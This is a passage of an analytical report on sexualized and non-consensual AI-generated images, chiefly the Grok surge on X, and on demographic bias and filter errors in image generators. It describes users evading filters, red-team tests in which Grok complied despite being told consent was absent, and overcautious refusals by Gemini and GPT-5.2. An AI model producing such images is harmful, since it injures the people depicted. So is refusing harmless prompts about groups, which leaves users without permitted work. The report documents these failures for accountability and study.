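The gap between 1.8 and 3 million comes mostly from what was counted and has little to do with the dates. The Center's period is two days longer, but those days came before the surge, and the two totals, 4.4 and 4.6 million images, are close. The Times counted only women, who made up 81 percent of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample. If the same was true of the Center's sample, counting only women would lower its figure from 65 percent to about 53, roughly halfway to the Times' 41.

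The rest of the gap probably comes from the classifiers. The Times used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It called its estimate conservative and gave no written definition of "sexual". The Center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge each image, according to Red Hot Cyber, and its definition included any revealing swimwear. The Center would therefore count an image of a woman in a bikini on a beach, but a classifier for sexual content might well not flag it.

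The apparent agreement between Oh's figure and the Times' estimate is partly a coincidence. Her 6,700 sexualized images an hour would come to about 1.4 million over nine days, close to the Times' estimate, but the two sources imply very different totals for all images. Oh calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized, as TechSpot reported, which implies about 7,900 images an hour in all, while the Times' total works out at about 20,400. Either Oh's collection caught only part of what @Grok posted, or she measured an unusually quiet day, which seems unlikely in the middle of the surge. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* wrongly places her count in late December, but Bloomberg's story of January 7 says that she counted "earlier this week".

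The Reuters count comes to about 600 attempts an hour, less than a tenth of Oh's figure. It includes attempts whether or not Grok complied and covers only one kind of edit, so it can't be scaled up into a total. It is better evidence of what users asked for.

The estimate of roughly 23,000 images of children is based on 101 images in the Center's sample, each representing about 231 posted images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes about age. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats the Center's label for the group, "likely" children. The Center separately estimated a further 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

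About 2 percent of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these people were dressed. Bouchaud checked that group by hand and found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent of the sample. The Center's figure was 0.5 percent. Either rate would mean thousands of images, and both may be right, because the periods differ and the Center also counted sexual poses and fluids.

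Later writers have often dropped these qualifications. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material, which presents an estimate as a minimum and a judgment of appearance as a legal category. Some of those images were surely illegal, but the Center's definition also includes images of a child in a revealing swimsuit, whose legality depends on the country and the image.

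### How many of the people had not agreed

None of these methods could measure consent. According to an AFP story carried by LexisNexis, the Center did not say how many of its three million images were made without consent. But the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes all three million as non-consensual.

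The totals include everything @Grok posted, so they cover invented people as well as real ones, users who asked for edits of their own photos, and people who were already wearing a swimsuit in the original. Musk's bikini picture of himself meets the Center's definition of a sexualized image, though he shared it happily. The number of images also isn't the number of victims, because users could edit one photo many times. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users.

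Still, a large share of the images probably did show people who hadn't agreed. In 97.5 percent of the replies that tagged @Grok, the person tagging it was not the author of the original post, though this is only a rough guide because it covers questions to Grok as well as image requests. The words "her", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most common in the image requests. Only 6 percent of the images showed recognizable public figures, so most of the rest were probably of ordinary users or minor influencers. Indicator reported a "conservative" estimate by Copyleaks, an AI detection company, of about one nonconsensual image a minute in the stream it observed for December 31. The Center's average for all sexualized images was 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Copyleaks doesn't seem to have observed the whole stream, so dividing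 one number by the other wouldn't give the share of images that were nonconsensual.

Even if only a tenth of the Times' 1.8 million images were non-consensual, that would be 180,000 in nine days. MrDeepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos were presumably more explicit and took more work, so the two figures measure different kinds of harm.

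The totals also omit private edits in the app, on the website and through the "Edit Image" button, because they cover only what @Grok posted in public. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes from the standalone service. X's own figure is much smaller. By March 6 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, a number that depends on people noticing and reporting the images.

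### Blaming the users

The first apparent admissions came from the chatbot. A post on the @Grok account expressed deep regret for a sexualized image of two girls aged about 12 to 16 and called it "a failure in safeguards". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) reported that a user had prompted this text and that xAI itself had stayed silent for days. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes another Grok post saying that "we" are urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". Reports have since treated such posts as company statements, but a language model will write an apology on request, whether or not the company is making repairs.

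When people at the companies did speak, they mostly talked about users. On January 3 Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it, and an X spokesperson repeated the line. Musk later said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts. The companies similarly told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words.

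Some users no doubt used prompts designed to get around the filters, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked, and the former xAI employee's estimate of 90 percent compliance is consistent with that. A bikini image is also not pornography in the ordinary sense, so many of the edits may not have broken any rule the filters enforced. If so, the problem in these cases was more a missing rule than classifier errors. However, xAI's policy clearly prohibited sexual images of children, and its filters let them through.

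The threat of consequences was also weaker than it sounded. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that X suspended some accounts and reported some users to the police, and that in July xAI sued one user who had generated sexualized images of adults and children. But according to Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, xAI's reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material almost always lacked key information, which made more than 90 percent of them useless.

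### The limit to paying subscribers

X's first visible restriction limited @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. The Times and the companies' account to the Canadian regulator date this to January 8, while AI Forensics gives January 9, probably because of a time zone difference.

The change greatly reduced the number of images but didn't stop people from making them. Verified users accounted for 22 percent of @Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images and digitally undress others, since the restriction on the @Grok account did not cover every other way to use the generator. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "a blunt instrument" and that "a month's subscription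 is not a robust solution". A payment record makes a user easier to trace, which may deter some people, but it does not improve the filter.

xAI also told the regulator that on January 8 it had stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. A dated log kept by Futurism contradicts this, recording on January 9 that paying users could still undress people on command. Even so, the account's output did change. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of the images from late December and in fewer than 10 percent of those from January 13 and 14. Most of that drop must have come before the better-known restrictions of January 14 could have had much effect, so some of the earlier changes evidently worked.

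### The restrictions of January 14

On January 14, X announced that it would no longer let anyone prompt the @Grok account for images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", which closed the apparent gap in the rules. xAI told the Canadian regulator that on the same day it extended the block on sexualized deepfakes to the chat window in X and to the standalone app and website, for both paying and non-paying users.

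According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X announced a worldwide block on edited photos of real people in revealing clothing, but said it would block newly generated images of that kind only where they were illegal. The Post reported that xAI would apply the same geographic limit in the Grok app, and found that US users could still make such images there afterward. Because the limit depends on the user's location, it does little to protect a woman in Britain if the man with her photo lives somewhere without such a law.

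Independent tests in the following weeks showed that the public @Grok account had improved more than the rest of the service. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and reported that the chatbot could still make sexualized images of people on January 20. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* described a test in which a male reporter from The Verge asked Grok to remove the clothes from photos of himself. Grok did so for free in the app, on the website and in X's chat window.

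Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave the chatbot a series of prompts and told it that the people in the photos did not consent. The reporters had uploaded ordinary clothed pictures of themselves, according to dev.ua, so nobody was harmed. In the first round, from January 14 to 16, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the picture was meant to humiliate. In a later round it fulfilled 29 of 43. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

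The reporters had told Grok the one fact that filters normally lack, and it usually made the picture anyway. That is hard to excuse as a limit of the technology, especially since three competitors' systems refused similar requests. The drop from 82 to 67 percent between the rounds is less informative because, with so few prompts, it could easily be due to chance.

### Later paywalls and what testers found

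By March 19 xAI had restricted Grok Imagine in the app and on the website to paying subscribers. Non-subscribers could still make a limited number of images in the ordinary chat. xAI also told the Canadian regulator that it had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, and of images of minors. X reported that its January measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator asked what number this reduction was measured from, which X had not given. xAI gave no figures for the standalone service. In its June findings the regulator concluded that the companies had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked, and it recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they did. The companies rejected the suspension but agreed to an annual outside audit and quarterly reports with statistics.

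Reporters kept finding images in the meantime. In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* identified dozens of sexualized images of real women that users had posted to X over the previous month. X's safety team responded that X prohibits using its tools "to undress real people". Dozens in a month is far fewer than in January, though a search by reporters finds only some of the images.

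IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarizes WIRED's June review of hundreds of public links on Grok's website. WIRED found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of famous women, including a member of the US Congress, and some were photorealistic. The site hides the dates of its images, so some of the material may predate the repairs, but some had appeared on X only days before. The content disappeared soon after WIRED asked about it.

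WIRED also tried some of the prompts on xAI's competitors, which were stricter. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Google's Gemini rejected one and produced an image for another. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters, which is decent evidence that some requests were being blocked. The remaining material was largely explicit video and fantasy scenes with celebrities, which is a different problem from strangers undressing women in public replies.

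X returned to its original explanation in November 2026, after the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued over the images (Associated Press, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Its statement said that people who made such material had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that "we acted promptly to tighten its protections". The companies say they learned of the problem on December 28 and introduced the first technical blocks on January 8. @Grok posted most of the 4.4 million images between those dates.

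## Non-consensual sexual images from other generators and who is depicted

Outsiders could count @Grok's pictures because the account posted them in public. Most generators deliver pictures privately, so nobody else sees them unless the user shares them. By then it is often hard to tell what software made them. The known cases from other companies are therefore mostly ones that journalists traced or reproduced themselves.

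### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, some of them violent, spread on X and on 4chan, an anonymous message board. One post drew more than 47 million views before it came down. The news site 404 Media linked the images to a group on the messaging app Telegram whose members used Microsoft Designer, an image generator, and traded advice on getting past its filters. Graphika, a firm that studies disinformation, traced the images to a 4chan community. Both accounts may be right, since the same people could have used both Telegram and 4chan, but neither proves that every image came from Designer.

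Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the images "alarming and terrible", and the company changed Designer's image model to prevent further abuse. A Microsoft engineer later said he had warned the company about its image tool before the images spread. Microsoft's change to the model could not remove the images already on X. X said it would suspend accounts that spread them, and it blocked searches for Swift's name for two days, but users kept reposting the images.

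The 47 million views show how widely one post was seen on X, but they are weak evidence of how often Designer's filters failed. A filter that misses only one prohibited request in ten thousand can still let through a picture that tens of millions of people see.

In August 2025, The Verge reported that xAI's Grok Imagine had also produced explicit images and videos of Taylor Swift, from an innocuous prompt. Nobody had to trick a filter to get them, so this failure is harder to blame on determined users.

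### Google's and OpenAI's image editors

In May 2025 Google released Try It On, a virtual dressing room that shows online shoppers how a garment might look on them. *Google's New AI Puts Breasts on Minors—And J. D. Vance* describes a test in which reporters uploaded pictures of famous men, including the US vice president and the pope, and chose clothes designed for women. The tool gave the men breasts, sometimes even when the garment was a T-shirt. It also sexualized photos of minors. A prompt filter would not have blocked these requests, because the reporters had only picked clothes from a shop. The model had presumably learned from catalog photos to associate such clothes with women's bodies, and only a check on the finished image could have caught the result.

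A case closer to the one at X came to light in December 2025, just before @Grok's output surged. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* described Reddit users trading tips on getting Google's Gemini to put clothed women in bikinis. One user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to remove the sari, according to Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) adds that another user promptly supplied the edited picture, and that the community, devoted to evading AI safety measures, has since been removed. WIRED's reporters then tried simple requests themselves, and both Gemini and ChatGPT turned photos of clothed women into bikini pictures.

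Legal Service India paraphrases the companies' replies. Google said it bans sexually explicit content and that its systems are always improving. That rule, like Grok's, may not cover bikini pictures. OpenAI said it prohibits changing a person's image without consent, and acknowledged that it had relaxed some limits on adult bodies. Editing a woman's picture to show her in a bikini without her consent violates OpenAI's consent rule. The same edit can therefore be classified as a missing rule at Google and as a failure to catch a prohibited image at OpenAI.

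Both products were still stricter than Grok. WIRED noted that most mainstream chatbots blocked outright nudity, and Particle.news reported that OpenAI's and Google's systems later refused requests like those in Reuters' test of Grok. The companies may have tightened their filters after WIRED's story, or the systems may have refused because the requests said the people depicted had not consented. WIRED's tests show that the bikini edits were possible in December 2025, but there were too few tests to estimate a failure rate, and they don't show how many people made such pictures.

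### Services built for the purpose

Nudification services sell fake nude images of real people, which Gemini and ChatGPT are supposed to refuse to make. If a boy uploads a classmate's photo and gets back a fake nude, the service has worked as intended, so it makes little sense to ask which filter failed. In 2023, boys in a town in southern Spain used one such website to make fake nudes of at least 20 local girls aged 11 to 17. Students at a New Jersey high school used the same site to make fake nudes of their classmates that year.

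The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, says in its data report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that nudification bots and apps can now also make sexual videos of anyone with a publicly available picture. Many of the apps don't work on pictures of men, according to an article by a deepfake researcher for the European Digital Media Observatory.

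Euronews (2026) reports more than 705 million worldwide downloads of "deepfake porn apps". That number includes downloads by people who never used the app, and it may include apps with innocent uses, so it can't be converted into a number of images or victims.

No sharp line separates these apps from ordinary photo editors. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that advertise undressing people, but a face-swap app advertised for making jokes can still put a colleague's face on a naked body. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) audited apps of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* and found most of them unsafe. An app with a legitimate purpose and no working safeguard resembles Grok's edit function more than it resembles a nudification service.

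### Models that run without the developer's filter

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the developer's filter and train the model further, for example to reproduce one person's likeness. IWF analysts found 202 such specialized models on a single dark web forum in December 2025, according to *Harm without limits* (2026). Some reproduced the faces of known abuse victims, child actors or young athletes.

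The same report calls open models the "tool of choice" for people who generate child sexual abuse material. Some of their forums ban members for using cloud services such as Grok Imagine, because a provider could trace them. This suggests that account monitoring deters at least some offenders from using cloud services, even if the filters miss many individual requests. It also pushes them toward software that nobody monitors.

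A company can still filter requests to an open model when they pass through its website. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, lets visitors use many of them on pages of its site called Spaces. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers gave the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces the same plain request to undress a woman in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine models complied.

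Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) also set up decoy Spaces that accepted requests but produced no images. In one week the decoys received more than 1,000 prompts, 73 percent of them sexual. Of the sexual prompts, 83 percent, or about 60 percent of all prompts, sought to undress or sexualize the person in an uploaded photo. Women made up 95 percent of the people in those photos. This is unusually direct evidence of what people ask for when they expect no filter, though visitors to an obscure editing page probably differ from users of a mainstream chatbot. The study left out private Spaces and relied partly on a language model to assess the material.

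Hugging Face had faced similar criticism over models that imitate celebrities. Its head of communications told Transformer, for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that its team is "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", and invited people to report what they find. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can make non-consensual intimate images. If a small nonprofit can do this from outside, Hugging Face could presumably do it too, without waiting for reports.

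### Members of the European Parliament

Few figures on victims can be tied to a specific generator. The counts of @Grok's posts measure the output of one filtered product, but studies of victims usually start from images that someone found or reported, regardless of which software made them.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), from the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, is the most systematic recent study of politicians. Between September 26 and 30, the researchers searched for the name of each of the 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or voyeuristic photos of women in public life. They used Google's search tools and did not download any of the sexual images. They found 50 MEPs, 46 women and four men, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, and sorted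 the results with five codes.

| Code | What the search found | Members |
|---|---|---|
| C | Manipulated sexual images live on a site | 8 |
| G | A page with the member's portrait or biography next to a link to a generation tool | 22 |
| S | An active page under the member's name, source photos, or a request for images | 11 |
| S- | A lingering search result whose content is gone or may never have existed | 37 |
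| R | A lingering search result from a site that has since gone offline, for example after a seizure | 26 |

A member can have several codes, so the rows add up to more than 50. The 46 women are about one in six of the women in the Parliament, while the four men are about one in a hundred of the men.

The search found live images of only eight politicians, all women, or about 3 percent of the women in the Parliament, though news reports could easily turn this into 50 politicians with fake nudes online. Some of the others may never have been in such a picture, because certain sites use politicians' names only to attract search traffic. But the search would have missed images in private chats, on social media, or on pages that don't name the woman, so the true number of women with fake sexual images could well be higher than eight, and the audit can't show by how much.

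The 22 pages coded G invite visitors to make the picture themselves, so they are evidence about nudification services. A search by name can't identify which generator made the existing images. It does show that traces can outlast a site, since ten members still had results from one that authorities had seized in June. Shultz and colleagues also cite research by HateAid, a German nonprofit, which found that 22 percent of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered giving up political work completely. Digital violence includes threats and stalking, so the share for deepfakes alone may differ.

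### Children

On October 5, 2026, the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, including images of children under two. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512. The 2026 total is nearly three times the average for a half-year of 2025. The usual figure of a 40 percent increase compares six months with twelve. Videos are counted separately and rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

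Some of that growth may reflect better searching. The foundation cautions that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also cannot see material kept on personal computers or exchanged over encrypted networks, so the true total is surely larger. However, one specialized model can produce any number of pictures of the same child.

These figures are a poor measure of how well commercial filters work. The foundation's analysts believe offenders mostly use open models. If so, most of the images never went through a provider's filter, and even a perfect filter on ChatGPT or Grok might barely change the total.

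Reports from children themselves come closer to counting victims. The foundation and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, where people under 18 in the UK can ask for help with sexual images of themselves. Since 2025, they have been able to say if they believe an image is fake. In IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 420 reports from the first half of 2026 involved suspected fakes, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed illegal material in 268 of the 2026 reports and 221 of the 2025 reports. The child decides whether to call an image fake, and the label covers AI, nudification tools and ordinary photo editing. Many victims never contact a helpline, and others don't know the images exist.

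Surveys can reach children who have not asked for help. Euronews (2026) cites a UNICEF study in 11 countries, according to which at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025. The total must be an extrapolation, since no survey interviews that many children, but it suggests that helplines and hotlines hear about only a tiny fraction of cases. Euronews also mentions research linking threats to publish sexual images with higher odds of self-harm and suicide attempts.

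Girls appeared in 98 percent of the foundation's 2026 images for which analysts recorded age and sex. In AI Forensics' sample from @Grok, a lower share of the people in minimal attire, 81 percent, were female. The difference may be partly because Grok also undressed men, which many nudification apps can't do.

The people who make the images are often as young as those in them. In 2024, fake sexual images spread through Telegram groups at more than 200 schools and universities in South Korea. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92 percent of the victims, and more than 80 percent of those arrested were teenagers. Surveys and police figures like these cover harm from any tool. A girl who finds a fake nude of herself in a class chat usually cannot tell whether it came from a nudification app, an open model, or a mainstream chatbot whose filter failed to block the request.

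## Biased output, overcorrection and uneven filtering

Biased output mostly arises without anyone asking for it. A user who types "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age or skin color, so the generator has to supply all three. If it nearly always produces a white man, the user may never notice, because nothing is wrong with any single picture.

### Skewed data and vague prompts

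If most training pictures captioned "doctor" show men, an image generator given that prompt will most likely produce a man. Generators can also exaggerate the skew in their data. Many use a setting called guidance, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely but also makes them more alike, so a group in 30 percent of the training pictures might appear in only 10 percent of the results.

Training data can also associate a group of people with sexual pictures. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that searches of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, repeatedly returned sexual pictures for words such as "Latina" and "nun", although the collection's makers had put the share of such material below 1 percent. Researchers at the University of Washington later found that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on data from a larger collection of the same kind, sexualized Latin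 American women in particular. A detector of sexual content scored its pictures of a woman from Venezuela at 0.77 and those of a woman from the United Kingdom at 0.16. The LAION-400M finding probably helps explain this bias.

A simple way to measure such a skew is the share ratio:

share ratio = group's share of the generated images / group's share of the reference population

Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the generated pictures of a job and 40 percent of the people who do it. The ratio is 10 / 40 = 0.25, so the group appears a quarter as often as it would in a representative sample. A ratio of 1 is an exact match, and anything above 1 means the group appears too often.

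For *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), a well-known early audit by Bloomberg, reporters used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 faces for each of 14 jobs, according to the summary *Stable Biases*. They added pictures for "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist", for a total of 5,100, and judged the gender in each picture by eye because software often mistakes women of color for men. Women rarely appeared as doctors, lawyers or judges. More than 80 percent of the "inmates" had darker skin, while people of color make up less than half of the US prison population, as Bloomberg noted. The first share is more than 1.6 times the second, but this ratio is rough because it compares skin tone with race.

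Gender balance has not steadily improved in later versions of Stable Diffusion. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 2,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with each of four versions. Men appeared in 77.0 percent of the pictures from version 1.5, 77.3 percent from 2.1, 81.0 percent from SDXL and 70.1 percent from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women made up 17 percent of the teachers in version 2.1's pictures, compared with 74 percent of actual teachers in the United States.

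Gupta and Brown also found men in 58 percent of the pictures of jobs held mostly by women, but this result is harder to trust. They sorted the pictures with DeepFace, a program trained on photos of real people, using a setting that returns an answer even when the program finds no face. They checked only 50 pictures by hand and agreed with the program on 48. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) describes a serious failure in one such tool, which discarded 81 percent of the clear images before classifying any.

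*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image generators with the same 75 prompts and scored the 965 resulting images. Men appeared in 93.0 percent of the images of male-dominated jobs, 22.5 percent for female-dominated jobs and 68.3 percent for jobs without a strong skew. Men hold about 81 percent of the real US jobs in the first group, so they appeared at 1.15 times their real share and women at only 0.37 times theirs. In the female-dominated jobs, where men hold 17 percent of the real positions, the images were slightly less stereotyped than the workforce, although Contreras reports the opposite. Contreras works for a company that sells evaluation tools and has an interest in showing that they are necessary.

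Prompts that don't mention a job produce the most lopsided results. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures from four phrases such as "a person" and "someone". The face-analysis program DeepFace classified 93.7 percent of the people from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as women and 70.6 percent of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. Combining the two sets gives 61.5 percent women, which hides most of the imbalance. The results from OpenAI's model also depended heavily on wording: the share of men was 99 percent for "a human being" but 27.5 percent for "someone". DeepFace classified about 96 percent of the people from each model as white, and it classified nobody in the 1,600 pictures from Google's model as Black.

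Prompts that hint at race don't fully correct this. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used surnames, places and jobs as hints and compared the results with US census data. Flux Schnell came closest, with an average total variation distance of 0.310, meaning about 31 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the census. Google's Imagen 4 Fast was almost as close, but it underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share exceeded 5 percent.

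Video generators have similar associations. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, made 3,660 videos with OpenAI's Sora. They converted each video into an embedding and measured whether it lay closer to videos of men or of women, and of white or of Black people. An occupation's videos lay closer to those of men when more of its actual workers are men (a correlation of 0.93), and closer to those of white people when more of its workers are white (0.83).

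UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a test in which six leading models wrote children's stories about animals. Tech Times UK's *AI Children's Stories Have a 'Neutrality' Problem* (2026) reports that only 2 percent of the characters were female and that the models used gender-neutral terms 57 percent of the time. If the rest were male, only about one in twenty characters with a stated sex was female. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) covers a broader study by the AI testing company Giskard, which found harmful associations in all 23 text models it tested, across ten languages.

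### Rewriting the prompt

In many commercial image generators, a language model expands or translates the user's prompt before passing it to the image model, and users of the web versions normally never see the rewritten prompt. A company can use this step to counter stereotypes by telling the language model to vary sex and ethnicity when a prompt doesn't specify them. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, found that rewriting prompts made the images more varied without any change to the image model, but that the results for elaborate prompts sometimes differed from what the user intended.

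The correction can produce inaccurate images even if every component follows its instructions. Suppose a user asks for "a German soldier in 1943". The prompt doesn't state an ethnicity, so the language model adds "Black" or "Asian", and the image model draws what the new prompt describes. The designers forgot to exempt prompts whose setting already determines who was there.

Sun and colleagues saw another kind of overcorrection when they added an instruction against bias to their Sora prompts. The instruction shifted the videos toward women and Black people regardless of the starting point. This brought the male-dominated and mostly white occupations close to neutral, but it strengthened stereotypes that already leaned in that direction. Janitors and postal workers became more strongly associated with Black people, and nurses with women.

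Rewriting prompts can also add stereotypes. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, sent 8,960 prompts in 15 languages to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 and examined the rewritten versions. The systems added words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" to prompts about Switzerland and the Nordic countries, almost regardless of topic. For each of these contexts, 77 to 96 percent of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words.

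To test whether rewriting the prompts changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos were typical of the Australian pictures only when the prompts had been rewritten. Because each model received both versions, the rewriting must have caused the difference. This full comparison covered only four English-speaking countries and one company's rewriter, and the image models added some Indian stereotypes even without rewriting.

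### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks, users were angry about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and about Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google disabled the tool on February 22, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. The pause applied to pictures of people.

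The next day a senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), which gave two causes. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive.

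The first cause accounts for the Black Nazi soldiers and the second for the refusals, at least in general. It is less clear why the refusals seemed to concentrate on white people. If the model had only become more likely to refuse prompts that mentioned race, it should have refused "a Black teacher" about as often as "a white veterinarian". The diversity tuning may have affected the refusals too, or users may have mostly shared the refusals that annoyed them. Nobody outside Google could count the refusals. Raghavan didn't explain whether "tuning" meant retraining the model, rewriting prompts or both. Either rewriting prompts or training that rewarded variety could easily have produced the soldiers.

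Raghavan promised extensive testing before pictures of people returned, but warned that Gemini might still produce embarrassing results. In August 2024, Google began letting paying subscribers generate people again, using a newer model. A year later, in *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, Sharon and Brichtova (2025) announced the model that Balestrio later tested.

Balestrio's results from January 2026 look like the opposite of the 2024 failure. Google had wanted requests for an unspecified person to produce a range of people, but its new model returned white people 96 percent of the time. Google may have abandoned the correction after the scandal. Balestrio tested the model through the API, so it is also possible that Google applies a correction only in the app.

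Complaints about unwanted variety also continue. The newsletter article *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes ChatGPT changing the people a user has specified for a picture. One bad picture isn't enough to tell whether prompt rewriting was the cause, because image models also ignore details for other reasons.

### Filters that treat groups differently

Filters can fail one group more often than another, either by missing harmful content or by blocking harmless content. OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images misses far more images of Black children than of other children, so it protects Black children too little. Nudity classifiers tend to block too many images of women.

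If most of the sexual pictures in a nudity classifier's training data show women, it may come to treat a female body as evidence of sexual content. Suppose a man and a woman pose in equally modest swimwear, and the classifier scores his picture 0.60 and hers 0.72. With a threshold of 0.70, the system blocks only hers. Applying the same threshold to everyone does not make the filter fair if the scores are too high for one group.

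*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on artworks. Two of them wrongly flagged pictures of women significantly more often than pictures of men. The rates may differ for ordinary photos.

This error also complicates research on how generators depict women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined images on Civitai, a site for sharing image models and their output. About 85 percent of the images of women were rated above the mildest level, compared with 74 percent of the images of men. But Civitai assigns its ratings partly with automatic classifiers, so some of the gap may come from the classifiers rather than the images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) gives the same warning about its own measurements of sexualized output.

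Filtering can also be uneven across countries. DALL-E 3 blocked 152 of Urman and colleagues' 8,960 everyday prompts, and GPT Image 1.5 blocked 105. Political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian places were overrepresented among those blocked. Imagen 4 blocked none, so the prompts were evidently possible to answer.

Text generators can refuse a prompt just because it names a group. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8 percent of the English prompts about a "Black person". Since the requests were the same in both languages, the model was probably reacting to particular English words rather than their meaning. Gemini refused no prompts in either language.

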